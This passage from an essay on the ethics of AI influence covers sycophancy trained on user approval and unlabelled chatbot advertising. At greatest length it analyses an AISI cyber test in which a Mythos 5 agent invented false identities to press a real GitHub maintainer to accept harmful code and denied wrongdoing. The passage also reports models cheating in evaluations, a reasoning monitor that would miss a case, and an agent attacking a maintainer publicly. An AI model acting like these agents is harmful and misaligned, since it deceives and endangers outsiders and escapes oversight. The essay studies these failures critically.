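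Carroll and colleagues use exploration as a hard case for definitions of manipulation that leave out intent. If a system does something covert and harmful while trying actions at random, it seems to have done so by accident, even though the behaviour is rewarded. A definition that counts this as manipulation would be too broad.

Whether the chatbot has intent after learning depends on how intent is defined. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The chatbot can observe thumbs-up and estimates how many each style will earn, so it arguably intends approval under this definition. It doesn't intend dependence, because it has no measure of it.

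This is a poor reason to excuse anyone. Marcia Baron's view that recklessness is enough for manipulation applies well to the company, which wants users' approval and lets software find any way of getting it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, including through its designers' aims or the product's purpose. It also suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Foreseeability is the best of these tests for a system that learns on its own, because it doesn't require guessing what goes on inside the software. Since OpenAI published its account, a developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can hardly claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

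The prohibition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) distinguishes purposeful from incidental manipulation by intent. If the purpose has to be a person's, a company could avoid this part of the prohibition by not checking what its system had learned.

Asking the system won't settle the matter. When Williams and colleagues had the models they had trained write out their reasoning before replying, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

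### Asking about preferences or changing them

A system can earn more approval by learning what people want or by changing what they want, and a count of approvals alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Suppose a woman starts using the chatbot in January to help her write better emails. By June she checks every email with it before sending, and she gives it a thumbs-up every day. If she had been asked in January whether she wanted to end up relying on it for every email, she might have said no. The company may still conclude that it has learned her preferences.

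Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly about such preferences. A social network could ask a user how much time he would like to spend on it next month and take his answer into account. It could also ask him afterwards whether he approves of how he has changed. The earlier answer deserves more weight when the system may have influenced the later one, though people are entitled to change their minds. Some people also want a system to change them, such as a student who asks a program to make her better at mathematics.

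After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may be safer than counting thumbs-up, because people have time to notice bad advice. But Carroll and colleagues had warned that training a system for long-term results gives it more opportunity to change people gradually. A system might make someone addicted over many steps, though it couldn't in one. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but they thought their method was too unstable to settle the question.

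### Advertising inside the answer

Advertisers give chatbot companies another reason to influence users. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024 and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have also put ads in AI products. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. The essay warns that a user who asks about a holiday won't know whether the chatbot recommends a hotel because it suits her or because the hotel pays.

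In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertising in a chatbot's answers on 179 people. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for writing, planning and whatever else they liked, while the software built a profile of each person from the conversation. One group saw no advertisements, one saw products worked into the answers without a label, and one saw the same kind of answers with a small "Sponsored" link.

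About 49 percent did not notice any advertising despite the label, and only three or four people clicked on it. Many noticed brand names but took them for ordinary suggestions. With the more capable of the two models, participants rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements the most credible and helpful, above those with no advertisements. Yet once participants learned about the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

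The groups were small, with around 30 people for each version of each model, and the chatbot advertised at every relevant opportunity, which a real company might not do. Even so, if these ratings were typical, a system that learned from them and could choose between no advertisement, a labelled one and an unlabelled one would learn to leave out the label.

The researchers also deceived their participants, but they had asked these people to join a study. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception to those who had seen advertisements and let them withdraw with full pay. A company may not ask its chatbot's users to take part in an experiment or explain it to them afterwards. It could at least disclose the advertising in the answer itself ("this hotel paid to be mentioned"), since several participants tried to control the advertisements by talking to the chatbot.

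### Limits, exclusions, volunteers and logs

The surest safeguard is to limit what a system may vary. A shop can give its software a list of true messages to choose from. A chatbot company can let its system vary the length and layout of answers but not emotional appeals or claims about itself. Such limits are easy to enforce when people write the options, but much harder when a model writes each reply from scratch, as with the repeated "bye" at Meta, which nobody there had listed as an option.

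A company can also limit the information the system has about people. Without data on users' traits, the system in the example would use the plain style for everyone, which would lower approval by 0.6 percentage points. But a long conversation reveals a good deal about a person even without a stored profile.

Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rate of wrongly agreeing with users was about three points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result points to a risk from careless instructions rather than from AI judges in general.

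Companies should clearly exclude vulnerable groups, such as children and people in a crisis, from tests that could hurt them. But a company must first identify these people, and a manipulative system would need just such a list of susceptible users. Exclusion also prevents the company from learning how a change affects them. If it tests a new style only on robust adults and then releases it to everybody, the excluded people get a version that was never tested on people like them. They should keep the old version until someone has studied the new one's effects on them with suitable consent and care.

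Opt-in tests deal with consent more directly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to add an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give feedback before a release. If volunteers supplied 5 percent of the million conversations and were typical of all users, about 1,000 a day would involve susceptible people, which is plenty to detect the difference in approval. But volunteers may like flattery more than most users do, and agreeing to a test doesn't protect anyone from becoming dependent. The company would still have to measure something besides approval and stop the test if the results looked bad.

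Logs let outsiders check what a system has been doing. A useful log would record, for each exploratory choice, the model's version, the options, the probability of choosing each one, the data the system had about the user and how the user reacted. Without such records, a company may be unable to reconstruct what it showed a particular person. Carroll and colleagues mention this problem in discussing advertisements aimed at individuals.

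An auditor who reads 100 of the million conversations at random can expect to find about two in the dependent style, and there is a 13 percent chance that she will find none. She would do better to pick out the conversations in which the system departed from its usual style and see who was in them. Since the logs would contain private conversations, she would need strict rules about what she may keep or pass on.

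Review boards can assess what a system is rewarded for, what it may vary and when it must stop, even when the model changes every five hours and they can't approve each version. They can then use the logs to check whether the system kept to those limits. Companies have little incentive to show these logs to outsiders. As Carroll and colleagues point out, platforms rarely allow research that might embarrass them.

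## AI agents that deceive outsiders during a task

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Unlike chatbots, which people choose to open, agents can also reach people who have never heard of them. This happened in July 2026 during a test by AISI, a British institute. Some of its researchers had helped run the persuasion experiments with volunteers.

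### What the agents did to people

To measure how well AI models can attack computer networks, AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

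In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nearly all came from Mythos 5, a model that the American company Anthropic restricts to selected partners.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

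Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. After failing to solve the exercise as intended, the agent mistook a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for part of the simulated network (Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026)). It proposed a harmful change to the project's code, looked up its maintainers, and invented several identities to press one maintainer to accept the change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one identity posed as an independent reviewer who vouched for the code, and that the agent denied any wrongdoing when another GitHub user called it malicious. The agent also contacted people directly to persuade them to run harmful code.

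The maintainer refused. The agent kept pressing, the maintainer refused again, and the agent stopped only when its time ran out, according to Infobae.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which may be right about damage to computers but leaves out how the agent affected people. A maintainer had to deal with a dangerous change and the invented people who supported it, and a member of the public made the effort to open the suspicious code in an isolated environment. As in the Linux study, the larger harm may be to trust, because a maintainer who has met one invented reviewer has reason to doubt the next real one. AISI itself says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse.

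### What AISI owed the bystanders

The maintainer was a bystander to AISI's experiment, which compared models and simulated networks. The American Common Rule doesn't bind a British government body, and a board that applied it might still have overlooked the maintainer. Because AISI wanted information about models, the board could have decided that the test had no human subjects, as Princeton's board did with the privacy emails.

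Sen and colleagues' standards for risky social research include a requirement to protect third parties, which is more useful here because it applies no matter whom the researchers are studying. It requires researchers to consider foreseeable risks to outsiders before they start. AISI says it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

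AISI had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of their hacking ability. Inventing people to deceive a stranger goes far beyond cheating in a test, but an evaluator who knows that agents break the rules of an exercise, and who connects them to the internet, ought to ask who else they could affect.

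Even a small risk adds up over many runs. If each of the 122 runs had an independent 1 percent chance of reaching an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so was about 71 percent. AISI couldn't have known the true figure, but it could have planned for the possibility by limiting which sites the agents could reach and having someone watch them as they worked. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

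AISI had authority over its own simulated network, and the developers let it switch off their filters. Neither arrangement gave AISI permission to involve the maintainers of an unrelated project.

### Whether the agent was experimenting on people

When the agent saw that its first approach to the maintainer had failed, it tried another. This looks a little like an experiment, but the agent was trying to get the maintainer to accept the code, not to learn how people react. A salesman who changes his pitch after the first one fails learns something about his customer without running an experiment.

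The line between experiment and manipulation is not perfectly sharp. If an agent sent three versions of a message to three groups of maintainers to find out which one they answered, that would be an experiment, even if it needed the answer only for its task. The exploring chatbot in the earlier example also came closer to an experiment than the agent AISI described. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that the agent made such comparisons, so its behaviour is better described as attempted manipulation inside somebody else's experiment.

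So the possible benefits to science don't help excuse what the agent did. They can count only in favour of AISI's test, and AISI could have tested the models without exposing anyone. Consent forms and debriefing wouldn't be the right remedy for the agent's behaviour either. A person hired to do the same exercise would have a simpler duty not to lie to the maintainer or try to harm their project. Whoever builds or deploys an agent should make it meet the same standard.

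On most accounts of manipulation, the false identities were wrong for much the same reasons as the false landlord in the rent debate. The maintainer couldn't easily have discovered that the reviewer and the author of the code were the same agent. The agent is still at fault even though the maintainer refused, because the attempt failed only through the maintainer's good judgment.

It is harder to say whether the agent knew it was deceiving a person. If it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was somewhat like an actor who lies on stage. AISI said in its first account that the evidence was mixed, and both organisations then investigated further.

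### What the replays found

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and AISI published a parallel investigation. Separate teams carried out the two analyses.

Anthropic ran replays, in which researchers take the record of what an agent did and let a model continue from a chosen point many times. They can also edit the record first, for example by adding a sentence to the agent's notes on its progress. If the model then behaves differently, the added sentence is probably the reason. Comparing replays with and without the edit is an A/B test with a model as the subject. Infobae reports the main results.

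| What the researchers replayed | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, just before the attack | Began it 83% of the time |
| The same, with a warning that real people could be harmed | Began it 13% of the time |
| Two newer Claude models and an internal research model | Began it 0 to 13% of the time |
| Mythos 5, with the attack under way | Stopped of its own accord 2% of the time |
| The same, with explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped 5% of the time |

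Anthropic calls the pattern in the last two rows "momentum". As the agent's notes filled with records of its own progress, it treated the plan as already justified and dismissed later signs of harm. If this explanation is right, a warning is much more useful before an agent approaches anyone than after.

When AISI told Mythos 5 in its notes that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The teams used different set-ups and probably different wording, which may explain why only Anthropic's warning worked. Until someone tries both warnings in the same set-up, it would be unwise to rely on either.

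In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on AISI's experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

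According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 never gave a faulty argument that its targets were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because the errors all favoured carrying on with the task. Simple confusion would probably have produced some errors in each direction.

### What replays can't show

Kumari notes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the replays behind the 83 percent figure began after the agent had already failed with the intended methods and found the wrong project. The figure therefore doesn't show how often Mythos 5 attacks people across all its tasks, or even across its hacking exercises. If one run in 50 got that far, an attack rate of 83 percent from there would mean attacks in fewer than 2 percent of all runs.

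The comparison with newer models has a similar weakness, because those models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had produced and might never have got into the same situation themselves. They may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

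Results from one scenario may not carry over to another. In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. When Anthropic simulated the most worrying one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a substantial improvement, but still well above the 0 to 13 percent in the later replays.

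A model's claim that nobody is real is also hard to interpret in a simulation, because there the claim is true. Anthropic was cautious about its September results for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model says it knows it is in one.

An agent can act recklessly even if it sincerely believes that a person is probably simulated. If deceiving and attacking a real person is 100 times as bad as needlessly giving up on an exercise, the agent should hold back whenever the chance that the person is real is above about 1 percent. iTnews quoted reasoning in which the agent that pressed the maintainer wrote that GitHub was more likely to be real than not, but the agent apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

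In one of the incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. This indifference went deeper than the indifference in Klenk's account of manipulation, because it concerned whether any people were there at all.

### Responsibility for a lie that nobody ordered

AISI neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed an instruction against deception. Anthropic says the filters in its general products would have blocked the behaviour at once, but evaluators routinely switch those filters off for tests like this one. AISI was relying on Anthropic's training while the filters were off, which left a gap in safeguards similar to the one in the Facebook study.

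AISI had more control over whether the agent could reach outsiders, since it chose the task, the internet access and the monitoring. Its mistakes in the instructions for some runs also led agents to infer that they could solve the exercise only by going beyond it. AISI shares the blame for any deception in those runs, much as a manager who sets sales staff an impossible target and never mentions honesty shares the blame for their lies. However, in some runs the agents had everything they needed and went beyond the exercise anyway, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation.

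Anthropic is responsible for training a model that would do this. It described the invented identities as a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its own tests, and it acknowledged that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic may be less to blame for this incident because its tests had missed the problem, but that can't excuse another one.

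Both organisations bear more responsibility for the deception than the word "accident" implies. Baron's point about recklessness and the test of foreseeability both apply to people who give a capable agent a goal and the means to contact strangers. Since August 2026, no evaluator can reasonably claim that such deception is unforeseeable.

The problem also occurs outside testing. Researchers at Anthropic describe a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. This was coercion more than deception, but neither this maintainer nor the one in AISI's test had agreed to what the agent did. When there is no evaluator, responsibility falls on whoever set the agent to work and on the developers of the model and its software.

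A useful rule would forbid agents to deceive anyone they contact, including people other than the user who gave them the task. An agent should treat people as real unless its operator has said which ones are playing a part. Its own conclusion that someone is simulated shouldn't be enough, because Mythos 5's reasoning went wrong at that step. Some exercises would fail because the agent was too careful, but evaluators can prevent this by telling it in advance which people are characters.

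Developers can't rely on the rule alone. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the worst of the four earlier incidents because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Software that checks whether an agent is contacting outsiders would be harder to mislead this way.

### Telling the people affected, and testing differently

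AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after it stopped the runs. It had already told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. This is much better than what the Zurich researchers did for the Reddit posters.

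A good notice would work like a debriefing, telling the maintainer which accounts were false, that one agent was behind them, who was running it and what may still need checking. It should also say what will happen to the record of the conversation. Researchers have since replayed that record, which presumably includes the maintainer's answers, so a bystander may have become part of a study. AISI and Anthropic had a strong reason to investigate, but they could still have asked how the maintainer wanted to be identified or quoted.

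AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened limits on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them, and it was resuming most of its work. iTnews reports that AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

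In September, AISI showed that it could study the same tendency without involving outsiders. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it used other language models to simulate the whole exercise, including everything the agent appeared to do on the internet, so no real person received a message from the agent. In the simulations, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attacked people and organisations outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

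Evaluators can test whether an agent deceives real people by using people who have agreed to take part, though an evaluator could object, as the Zurich researchers did, that only a live test shows what happens with real people. AISI could pay experienced maintainers to look after a copy of a project on a closed network for a few months, after telling them that some contributors might be AI agents using false identities. The maintainers would know roughly what they had agreed to and could leave at any time, and AISI would learn how often they caught the agent.
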